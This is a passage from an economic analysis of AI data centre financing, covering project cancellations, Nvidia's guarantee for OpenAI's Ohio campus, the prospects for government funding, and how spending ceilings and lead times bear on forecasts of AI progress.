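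None of these counts gives the share of projects that stopped for lack of money. The most detailed breakdown comes from Relae, another data company, which found that 16 American projects stopped after community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally rejected seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Because Relae counted only projects that had met opposition, its figures can't show how common opposition is as a cause compared with the others.

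The following cases can at least be sorted by their main reported cause.

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Money | A Microsoft data centre in Kenya stalled after talks over government payment guarantees broke down |
| Power | Microsoft reportedly withdrew from an Nscale site in England that may have no grid power until the 2030s |
| Permits and zoning | US local governments rejected seven projects, and zoning bans stopped four |
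| Local opposition | Developers withdrew five US projects after community opposition |

Local opposition also led to the rejections and zoning bans, so at least 16 of these 18 cases had a political cause. But that share mostly reflects how Relae chose its cases. Financial failures may also be harder to find, because developers have little reason to announce that they ran out of money.

The causes can also combine. A bank may refuse a loan because a site has no grid connection, and a year-long permit dispute adds a year of interest. Christian reports that people in the industry said high interest rates and weak bond markets threatened their plans. If borrowing had been cheaper, some developers would probably have waited longer for power or a permit.

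Relae valued the 16 projects stopped that quarter at $64 billion. At that rate, a year's losses would come to $256 billion, or about 18 percent of the $1.4 trillion in projects that GlobalData counted as announced in 2025. That is a large loss of planned capacity, though the comparison is rough because Relae covers only the United States. Most of the losses probably came before construction. Similarly, utilities cancelled nearly half of the reactors they ordered but less than a quarter of those they had begun to build.

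### Whether revenue can cover the spending

The money to repay lenders and reward shareholders eventually has to come from customers. Gartner estimates that data centre owners would have to earn $8.5 trillion by the end of 2030 to pay for the buildings and equipment they have announced, meet the cost of financing them and give investors the return they expect. It forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion, about 42 percent of that. Cooter also cites the consulting firm Bain, which expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031. AI services would have to bring in more than $6 trillion a year to pay for that.

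The investor David Cahn reached a similar conclusion in 2025 in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. He argued that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as humans, could justify the construction that companies were proposing for the next decade. He expected today's AI to earn a lot of money, but not enough to justify building on that scale. He also noted that many leading researchers were pushing back their forecasts for AGI while companies planned to spend as if it were close.

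Revenue has since grown much faster than one might expect from these arguments. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from just over $5 billion when Cahn wrote to more than $47 billion by May 2026. ChatGPT's was about $12 billion when Cahn wrote, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February 2026. Cloud companies are growing quickly too, with Google Cloud's revenue doubling in a year to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

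Whether this growth is fast enough depends on how long it lasts. Suppose all AI revenue attributable to data centres is $150 billion in 2026, an invented figure. Annual revenue would have to multiply by about 1.85 each year for the total from 2026 through 2030 to reach $3.6 trillion, and by about 2.4 each year for it to reach $8.5 trillion. Anthropic has been growing much faster than either rate. But at the higher rate, the industry's revenue would be about $5 trillion in 2030 alone. AI would probably have to be transformative, or close to it, to earn that much, so Cahn's basic point still stands.

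Builders can also close the gap by building less. If they spent only 42 percent of what they have announced, and the revenue they needed fell in proportion, Gartner's $3.6 trillion would be enough. In practice the cut would help less than that, because fewer data centres would also mean less AI to sell. Some investors already expect less construction. Thoelcke quotes one who had projected $7 trillion of data centre spending by 2030 and now thinks it may be $3 trillion to $4 trillion. Over four years, that is $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, which is near or somewhat above the present level.

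So far there is no sign of the unsold capacity that usually follows overbuilding. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that it was "largely sold out through 2027", and its prices for older Nvidia chips had risen 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. Long Yue reports that Oracle had 97.9 percent of its AI chips in use and renewed or resold expiring contracts at a 20 percent higher price, even though most of the chips were at least four years old. Those higher prices are good news for lenders, who had reason to fear their collateral would quickly become worthless.

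Full data centres are weaker evidence that people will pay enough for AI. Much of the demand comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute with investors' money as well as their own revenue. Anthropic uses most of its compute for research. If investors stopped funding that research, cloud companies could lose tenants even while the number of AI users kept growing. Lenders should therefore give more weight to whether AI developers' revenue is catching up with their compute bills than to how full the data centres are.

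## Whether governments would pay for AI

Governments already help build frontier AI, mainly by supplying land, power and cheap loans. Private investors still pay for nearly all the chips and buildings. If those investors stopped, a government would have to spend far more than it does now to replace them.

### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

The largest project with this kind of help is a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, at and around a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy will build and own it, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia (2026), which will supply the chips, announced plans for eight gigawatts of computing and at least ten gigawatts of new power generation. The first 0.8 gigawatts should open in 2028 and the last in 2032, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks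 with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the project will cost more than $500 billion, including chips.

The US government provides some of the land and will control the power. Japan has pledged $33 billion for a gas power plant, equal to about 7 percent of the cost of the campus, under a trade deal that also lowered American tariffs on Japanese goods. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is involved in deciding who gets the power, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have also talked to him. The campus can't run without electricity, so the US government has more influence over it than the size of Japan's pledge suggests.

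Other sites may follow. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes early plans by two energy investors and the Energy Department for another old enrichment site, in Kentucky.

### What Nvidia guaranteed

The guarantee for the Ohio campus comes from Nvidia, not from a government. OpenAI needed one because it has no investment-grade credit rating (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). In July 2026 the two companies were discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the lease and the construction debt, and separate financing of up to $350 billion for chips. In August they agreed on a guarantee of at most $105 billion.

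Most of the reduction came from covering only about half the campus. Nvidia (2026) said in its quarterly report that the guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to support about 3.8 more. If the $250 billion was for all eight gigawatts, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $25 billion in the final deal. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) thought the original plan had made Nvidia's investors very nervous.

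The guarantee works as follows:

1. Cover for each of nine data centres begins only when the building is ready and OpenAI's lease on it starts, between 2028 and 2030.
2. The amount Nvidia could owe falls as OpenAI pays its rent.
3. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy looks for a new tenant at the same price and, failing that, a buyer.
4. Nvidia pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers.
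5. OpenAI must then repay Nvidia.

If the guaranteed value of one data centre is $11 billion and SB Energy recovers $8 billion from a new tenant, Nvidia pays the remaining $3 billion. Nvidia can then claim that amount from OpenAI, though OpenAI probably couldn't pay if it were insolvent. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, stresses that Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's own description, in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, is a little broader and includes "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a commitment on the value of the site.

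The guarantee starts when a building opens, so it doesn't protect anyone who pays for construction. In August, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reported that SB Energy had not settled how to finance the campus, and that some of the money might come from a stock-market listing. SB Energy postponed that listing in the autumn. The project could run short of money even with a very large guarantee.

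Nvidia has a strong reason to take the risk because it expects each generation of chips at the first 4.25 gigawatts to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, describes concern that such deals create artificial demand for chips. Nvidia replies that OpenAI will pay the rent, which is a fair answer as long as OpenAI can pay it.

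Nvidia could easily afford the guarantee today. It earned $71.5 billion before tax in the three months to July, so $105 billion is less than five months' profit at that rate. But like Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic, Nvidia's would be weakest in an AI crash. Lenders would value a federal guarantee most then, because a national government's income depends much less on AI.

### Other public money for AI

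Most federal lending so far has been for electricity. In July 2026 the Energy Department finalised a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas, partly to supply data centres (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). In November 2025 it lent $1 billion towards restarting the Three Mile Island reactor. These loans remove real obstacles, but they are tiny compared with the industry's spending. The largest cloud companies' capital spending equals the Texas loan every day and a half.

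The state pays for a much larger share of AI investment in China than in the United States. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) that year, with about 400 billion yuan coming from government. A crash in private investment would therefore remove a smaller share of AI funding in China than in the United States. But China's estimated total was less than a quarter of the $416 billion that the largest American cloud companies spent that year on capital investment of all kinds.

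Governments in the Gulf mostly act as investors. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first funders of Stargate and joined a group that agreed in 2025 to buy a data centre company for $40 billion. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and AI models. These funds can wait longer for a return than most private investors, but they may stop investing if AI doesn't produce one.

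### The dispute over a federal guarantee

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could help finance AI chips. But within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "there will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

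In 2025, both the US government and OpenAI showed interest in public funding for AI infrastructure. A July executive order required the Commerce Department to support large data centre projects financially, and listed loans, guarantees and grants as possible methods. In a letter to the White House that October, OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to consider loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. Altman acknowledged discussing guarantees for chip factories.

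Later that November, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. He did not promise a rescue, but a government that wanted to justify one would probably use the same argument.

His earlier refusal is most believable if a single company fails. If OpenAI collapsed while Google and Anthropic were healthy, they could hire its staff and rent its data centres, but nobody would be left to take over if investors abandoned all the developers at once. A refusal made in good times also doesn't bind a later government, for the same reasons that soft budget constraints are so common.

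### Why a government might step in

Military rivalry is the main reason to expect governments to fund AI itself. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued earlier that year in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take charge of frontier AI once it understood the military stakes.

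People who find it plausible that governments would pay for frontier AI often compare it with the atomic bomb. The hardest part of making a bomb was producing the fuel, which took enormous plants that few countries could build. If the most capable AI needs a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more, a government would have a similar facility to fund and guard. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China suggest that officials already think partly in these terms.

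Governments could also step in to limit damage to the wider economy, but that might not rescue AI. In October 2008 Congress approved $700 billion to stabilise the financial system after losses on American mortgages. The money helped save the banks but didn't revive house building. Builders started about 550,000 American homes in 2009, down from about 2.1 million in 2005. If AI loans went bad, a government could similarly protect banks and pensions while data centre construction collapsed.

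### Why a government might refuse

Some critics of Aschenbrenner argue that a national AI project is far from inevitable, because most technologies with military uses were never developed through a national project. Electricity, steel and computers transformed warfare, but armies mostly bought them from private suppliers. Governments paid for some of the early research, including the network that became the internet, but on a far smaller scale than the Manhattan Project.

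Which side is right depends largely on how many organisations can build the most capable systems. If only one or two clusters in the world are large enough, AI is like the atomic bomb, and a government has a strong reason to take it over. A government would gain much less from a single expensive programme if more efficient algorithms keep making such systems cheaper, which would make AI more like electricity. Several companies are close to the frontier in 2026, so the comparison with electricity fits better for now, though a large rise in the cost of staying there could change that.

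A government can also take control of frontier AI without funding its development. It could offer a developer protection against foreign spies in return for a say in its decisions, or threaten to regulate it. The Pentagon could buy access to models as an ordinary customer. So even if states come to control frontier AI, as some predict, they won't necessarily fund it.

Timing is the hardest problem for anyone relying on a government rescue, because investors would most likely stop paying after AI had disappointed them, and officials would be looking at the same disappointing systems. A government would be more willing to pay if AI were clearly powerful but unprofitable, for example because competition had driven prices down. That is possible, but it is only one of the ways private funding could fail.

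### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 what a US national project could achieve by the end of 2027. They considered a budget of $122 billion a year, the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak, and one of $244 billion, which matches NASA's share during Apollo. For the larger budget, the calculation goes like this:

1. About 80 percent of the money, or $195 billion a year, buys computing hardware.
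2. A dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, so three years of purchases equal about $779 billion at first-year prices.
3. Each of those dollars buys 44 billion operations a second, using low-precision arithmetic.
4. The project trains one model on all the chips for 100 days, at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

The larger budget would give about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, and the smaller one half as many. A second method assumes that the project pools most of the country's AI chips, including future sales, which would equal 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The published estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results and is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run known at the time.

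The paper estimated that this would put AI about two years ahead of schedule. Epoch AI now reports fivefold yearly growth. At that rate, private developers would reach the same size around the end of 2028, so the advantage looks closer to one year.

They also calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply that much, and the president could use the 1950 Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. Power may be a tighter limit than they found, because at Epoch AI's more recent estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, spending $244 billion a year for three years would pay for about 19 gigawatts.

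The estimate assumes money and political support, so it is not evidence that a government would provide them. Berg and Ho list other reasons it might be too high. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and a huge government order could push up their price. Developers also need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one.

### Comparing a rescue with private spending

When the estimate came out, $244 billion a year sounded like an extraordinary effort. Private companies have since gone far beyond it.

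| Yearly sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| National project at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP | $122 billion |
| National project at NASA's share of GDP during Apollo | $244 billion |
| Compute for OpenAI and Anthropic, at 2026 rates | About $90 billion |
| The five hyperscalers' cash shortfall, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $126 billion |
| Nvidia's data centre revenue, at its latest quarterly rate | $430 billion |
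| The largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 | $777 billion |

Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in one quarter, nearly as much as the smaller national project would spend in a year. Even the larger project would replace only 31 percent of the cloud companies' capital spending. Replacing all of it would take about 2.5 percent of US GDP, roughly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

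A rescue wouldn't have to cover all AI spending. The smaller budget would almost cover the five hyperscalers' cash shortfall if their other income held up. It would also more than cover the current compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic. But if a year later OpenAI's bill had tripled and Anthropic's had quadrupled, as Epoch AI's growth rates imply, the two companies would need about $310 billion, which is more than even the larger budget. A government could therefore afford to keep frontier AI at its present size, but sustaining its recent growth would soon cost more than any peacetime precedent suggests a government would spend.

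Loan guarantees would look cheaper because, under American budget rules, the government records only the loss it expects, not the full amount guaranteed. If it guaranteed $500 billion of loans, expected a fifth of them to default and thought lenders would recover half the money from those that did, the recorded cost would be $50 billion. For this reason, guarantees seem a more likely form of rescue than a national project. They could persuade lenders to fund the completion of sites that already had tenants. But they would do little for a developer whose customers weren't paying enough, because the developer would still have to repay the loans.

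A government could also start with chips that private investors had already bought. Berg and Ho think that pooling existing resources could make the largest training run four to five times bigger, even without extra power. After a crash the chips might be cheap, so a determined state could probably train one record-size model for much less than the industry spent.

### How governments could slow AI down

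Government bodies can have opposing effects on the same project. The Trump administration is rushing the environmental review of the Ohio campus's power plant, which would be the largest fossil-fuel plant ever built in the United States, according to Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026). But on November 19, 2026, state regulators were still considering the first 1.7 of the planned 9.2 gigawatts, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). Analysts interviewed for *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) saw more pitfalls than promise in the plan.

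Local support also costs money. Pike County (2026) has proposed to exempt the data centres from property tax for 15 years in return for payments of $1.5 billion, and has asked residents to comment before it signs. Of that, $120 million is due whatever happens, and the rest depends on how many of the 17 buildings SB Energy completes. If it stopped after nine, the county would expect about $850 million. People close to the project told Rooprai and Bautzer that they saw little risk of delay from local opposition.

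Local opposition has already stopped projects, including 16 that Relae counted in one quarter. Some places have temporarily banned new data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban in August 2025. A developer usually loses a site and some months to a local ban. Bans would seriously limit construction only if so many places adopted them that developers ran out of land with power nearby.

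Rules about electricity can discourage projects without banning them. Since 2025, Ohio has required large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. After the state approved the rule, requests for connections fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, so construction should fall much less. A well-funded developer would normally pay the extra charge, since electricity is a small share of its costs.

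The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections could make a rescue harder, since large new guarantees or spending would normally need approval from Congress. Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow data centre construction. A national ban on construction is unlikely while Trump is president, because overriding his veto would take two thirds of both chambers.

Democrats are also divided. Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with them, called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres. Virginia's Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, has opposed bans and defended the industry as important to the economy and national security. Tougher rules on who pays for power, and more state limits, therefore seem more likely than a nationwide halt to construction. Even under a national moratorium, developers could build abroad. The United Arab Emirates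 is planning a five-gigawatt campus with OpenAI among its first users, though the most advanced chips need American export licences.

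## Turning a spending limit into a forecast

Spending on AI can't grow much faster than the economy forever, whoever pays for it. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate when that growth will end and how quickly AI will improve afterwards. People have published estimates of this kind since 2018, and some are now old enough to check.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford this growth. Carey estimated that the largest experiment, which trained the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. The price of compute was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so if the trend continued, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold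 every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey assumed that a company might spend up to $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. The trend would reach the company limit in about four years and the government limit in five or six. If hardware became far cheaper, the trend might last ten years.

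The trend ended much sooner. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, written almost three years after OpenAI's report, concludes that the trend stopped at about the time OpenAI described it. Carey had presented the dates as upper bounds, so this doesn't contradict the forecast. But no experiment had come close to costing $20 billion, so that ceiling didn't cause the slowdown. AI also kept improving, and Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

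Carey also noted that 3.5 more years of the old trend would provide enough compute to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, based on a median estimate of the compute required. If that were enough for human-level AI, developers could reach it before a spending limit stopped them.

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the 2018 trend again, using Google's prices for rented chips. On that trend, a training run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021. The cost would pass that of the Apollo programme in October 2024 and US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

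They put the Apollo programme's peak at 2.2 percent of GDP, but that was its share of federal spending. Its share of GDP was about 0.4 percent. The mistake hardly affects their argument, because costs on this trend grow fivefold in eight months. The corrected date is early 2024.

Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and AI progress to slow but not stop. They were right about the trend. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. Had the trend held, a training run would have cost that much about three and a half years earlier. They also expected progress to come to depend much more on efficiency and specialised systems than on buying compute, but developers kept buying several times more compute each year.

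Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used a spending limit to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how much compute such a system might need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. By default, she assumed that somebody would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Training Grok 4 cost about half of what she assumed for 2025.

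Other forecasters predicted spending much less accurately. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with predictions by superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than GPT-4 had cost in 2023. They also expected spending to take more than eight years to double.

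Cotra's forecast failed mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Her central date for transformative AI was in the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on spending and chip prices. However, she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, and it tripled each year. Effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Tom Davidson's later version of the model gave a median date of 2043, but gives 2030 with the corrected rates.

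Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were far more pessimistic in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Their forecast required AI to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. They broke this into ten steps and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. Three of the steps concern cost.

| Step | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do an hour of human work for under $25 | 16% | Hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and they expected at most a 100-fold gain in 15 years |
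| Industry builds enough chip and power plants | 46% | AI might need anything from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion |
| No severe depression delays AI past 2043 | 95% | They put the chance of a depression at 10 percent, with an even chance that it would cause such a delay |

The probabilities of the three cost steps multiply to about 7 percent. Those of the other seven, which include better algorithms, cheap robots and the absence of a major war, multiply to 5.7 percent. All ten together give 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that each step is necessary.

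Nobody can score this forecast until 2043, but investment has already grown much faster than they expected. They described 50 percent yearly growth in Nvidia's data centre revenue as blistering. At that pace, revenue would have grown from about $16 billion a year to $430 billion a year in 2031, but it reached that level in 2026. They also thought one company might find it wildly difficult to raise $100 billion for research and development. Anthropic's stock-market listing and the loans for its data centres and chips have since raised more than that in total.

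Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most aggressive of these forecasts in 2024. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, assumes that training compute will keep roughly tripling each year and that total AI investment will keep roughly doubling. A cluster is a group of connected chips that can train one model, and the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measurement.

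| | Forecast for 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | About 1 million H100s | Equivalent of 1.5 million H100s |
| Power of that cluster | About 1 gigawatt | Just under 1 gigawatt |
| AI investment in the year | About $500 billion | $777 billion by the largest cloud companies, not all of it for AI |

These forecasts have been accurate so far, and the one for investment may have been too low. Aschenbrenner also expected $1 trillion of investment in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion that year.

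The $1 trillion cluster that Aschenbrenner forecast for around 2030 is a harder test. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would have a capacity of about 26 gigawatts. If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 26 gigawatts in about four years, which matches his date. But that one site would cost more than the largest cloud companies' entire capital spending in 2026. Aschenbrenner also thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. On the same trend, the largest site would cost $100 billion in early 2028.

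### Years until a ceiling

All these forecasts use some version of the same formula. If spending grows by a constant factor each year, the number of years until it reaches a ceiling is:

t = ln(ceiling ÷ spending now) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose AI spending can't exceed 5 percent of US GDP, or about $1.55 trillion a year. The largest cloud companies' spending of $777 billion is about half of that. At the 60 percent growth TrendForce expects, spending would reach the limit in t = ln(1.55 ÷ 0.777) ÷ ln(1.6), or about 1.5 years.

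The table below repeats the calculation for other ceilings. The growth factors are 1.9 (the cloud companies in 2026), 1.6 (TrendForce's figure for 2027) and 1.23 (the recent growth in the companies' operating cash flow).

| Ceiling, share of US GDP | Amount per year | Years at 1.9 | Years at 1.6 | Years at 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.93 trillion | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5% | $1.55 trillion | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
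| 10% | $3.1 trillion | 2.2 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 20% | $6.2 trillion | 3.2 | 4.4 | 10.0 |

The growth rate matters more than the ceiling. At the 2026 growth rate, doubling the ceiling adds only about a year. Slowing growth to the pace of cash flow triples the time needed to reach any ceiling. Under Cotra's assumptions, the cost of a training run starts at $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years, and reaches 1 percent of GDP in about 16 years. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, it would get there in about six.

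Economic history gives only a rough idea of where the ceiling might be. Situational Awareness notes that British railway investment in the 1840s totaled about 40 percent of one year's GDP, or an average of 4 percent a year. Spending 10 percent a year on one technology in peacetime would far exceed any precedent it lists. US GDP is also an imperfect yardstick, because the cloud companies build and sell abroad, and the same dollar amount is a much smaller share of world output.

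Economic growth raises the ceiling over time. If GDP grows 5 percent a year, the forecaster can account for this by dividing the growth factor for spending by 1.05. At 1.6-fold annual growth, spending would then reach the 10 percent ceiling in 3.3 years, only slightly later than the original 2.9. AI that greatly accelerated the economy would change the result much more, but such AI would already be transformative. The formula therefore gives the time available for AI to become transformative or earn enough to pay for its own growth.

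### How one developer can outgrow the industry

A single developer can grow faster than total spending by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and other uses.

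OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold. If two leading developers together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and keep growing at OpenAI's rate while the total keeps tripling, their share rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80 percent within five. Once they have nearly all of the world's computing power, they can't keep growing faster than the total.

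After that, Epoch AI calculates, fourfold growth would require total capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If chips keep improving at the current rate Epoch AI gives, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically accelerating economic growth.

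One developer's spending would become large even sooner. Anthropic's compute bill, now about $40 billion a year, would reach 1 percent of US GDP, or $310 billion, in about 18 months if it quadrupled every year, or in 22 months if it tripled.

Developers can also use more of their own compute for the final training run, leaving less for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Raising that share to half would allow a run five times as large. If OpenAI also increased its share of the world's compute from 10 to 40 percent, the run could be 20 times as large without any growth in the world's total. That equals almost two years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

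Record training runs could therefore keep growing for a while after the industry's spending levelled off, so a forecaster who watched only those runs would notice the shortage late.

### Why larger investments take longer

The ceiling formula assumes that investors can increase spending as fast as they like. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow earlier because of lead times, the time between deciding to invest and having the asset in use. Investors don't know what a thousand times more compute would earn, so they will probably fund a smaller increase, wait to see what it earns and then decide again. Each wait gets longer as the projects get bigger.

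| What a developer needs | Compute investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

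Lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, whose compute was then worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. That trend alone would produce a $1 trillion cluster around 2030, but the accumulated delays from longer lead times moved the projected date to around 2035.

Epoch AI raised several objections to its own forecast. Investors might not have to wait for a product if better tests could predict what an AI model will earn. Builders can also work much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. A project of that size typically takes up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and AI or robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI conceded that the delay might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, but still expected a slowdown.

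So far developers' spending has accelerated, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Construction has not become much faster, and a gigawatt data centre still takes about two years to build, which is within the model's range. But the model's assumption about how long investors would wait between commitments was apparently wrong, since lenders backed Anthropic before its revenue had caught up.

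Companies have also shortened the effective wait by opening sites in stages. When Epoch AI published the model, it expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre.

The model could still be right at a larger scale. Chip makers can serve more AI customers for a while by making fewer chips for phones and laptops. After that they need new factories, which take four or five years to build, so whoever pays for them must guess demand that far ahead. Investors who have just lost money on data centres would probably be slow to take that risk.

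### If spending froze

Even if spending stopped growing, developers would keep getting more from each dollar. Epoch AI's growth rates give a rough estimate of the effect:

- Today, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so the pace is 5 × 3 = 15 times a year.
- With frozen spending, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, so the pace would be 1.49 × 3 = 4.5 times a year.
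- On a log scale, the frozen pace is ln(4.5) ÷ ln(15), or about 55 percent of today's.

A log scale is right here because of the scaling laws. A developer with a frozen budget would need about 1.8 years to make the progress it now makes in one. The least certain number is the growth in algorithmic efficiency, which ranges from two to six times a year. With a frozen budget, the developer would progress at 47 percent of today's pace if efficiency doubled each year and 64 percent if it grew sixfold.

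Longer training runs also account for part of today's growth. According to Epoch AI, frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. This can't continue for long, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake one that is still training. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. The following breakdown separates out this effect.

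| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of progress on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3 | 41% |
| More money spent on chips | 2.4 | 32% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 15% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 15 | 100% |

Once runs stop lengthening, the pace will fall from 15 to about 10.7 times a year unless developers add chips faster. Freezing budgets would then leave 63 percent of the pace that developers could otherwise have kept up. A freeze therefore looks less damaging when compared with this slower pace than with the current one.

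The bigger weakness in the calculation is that it treats algorithmic progress as independent of spending. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. If a freeze also halved algorithmic progress on a log scale, efficiency would improve 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. Total progress would then be about 2.6-fold a year, or 35 percent of today's pace.

A spending limit's effect on a forecast depends on how much more effective compute transformative AI requires. Nobody knows that amount, so the amounts below are only examples.

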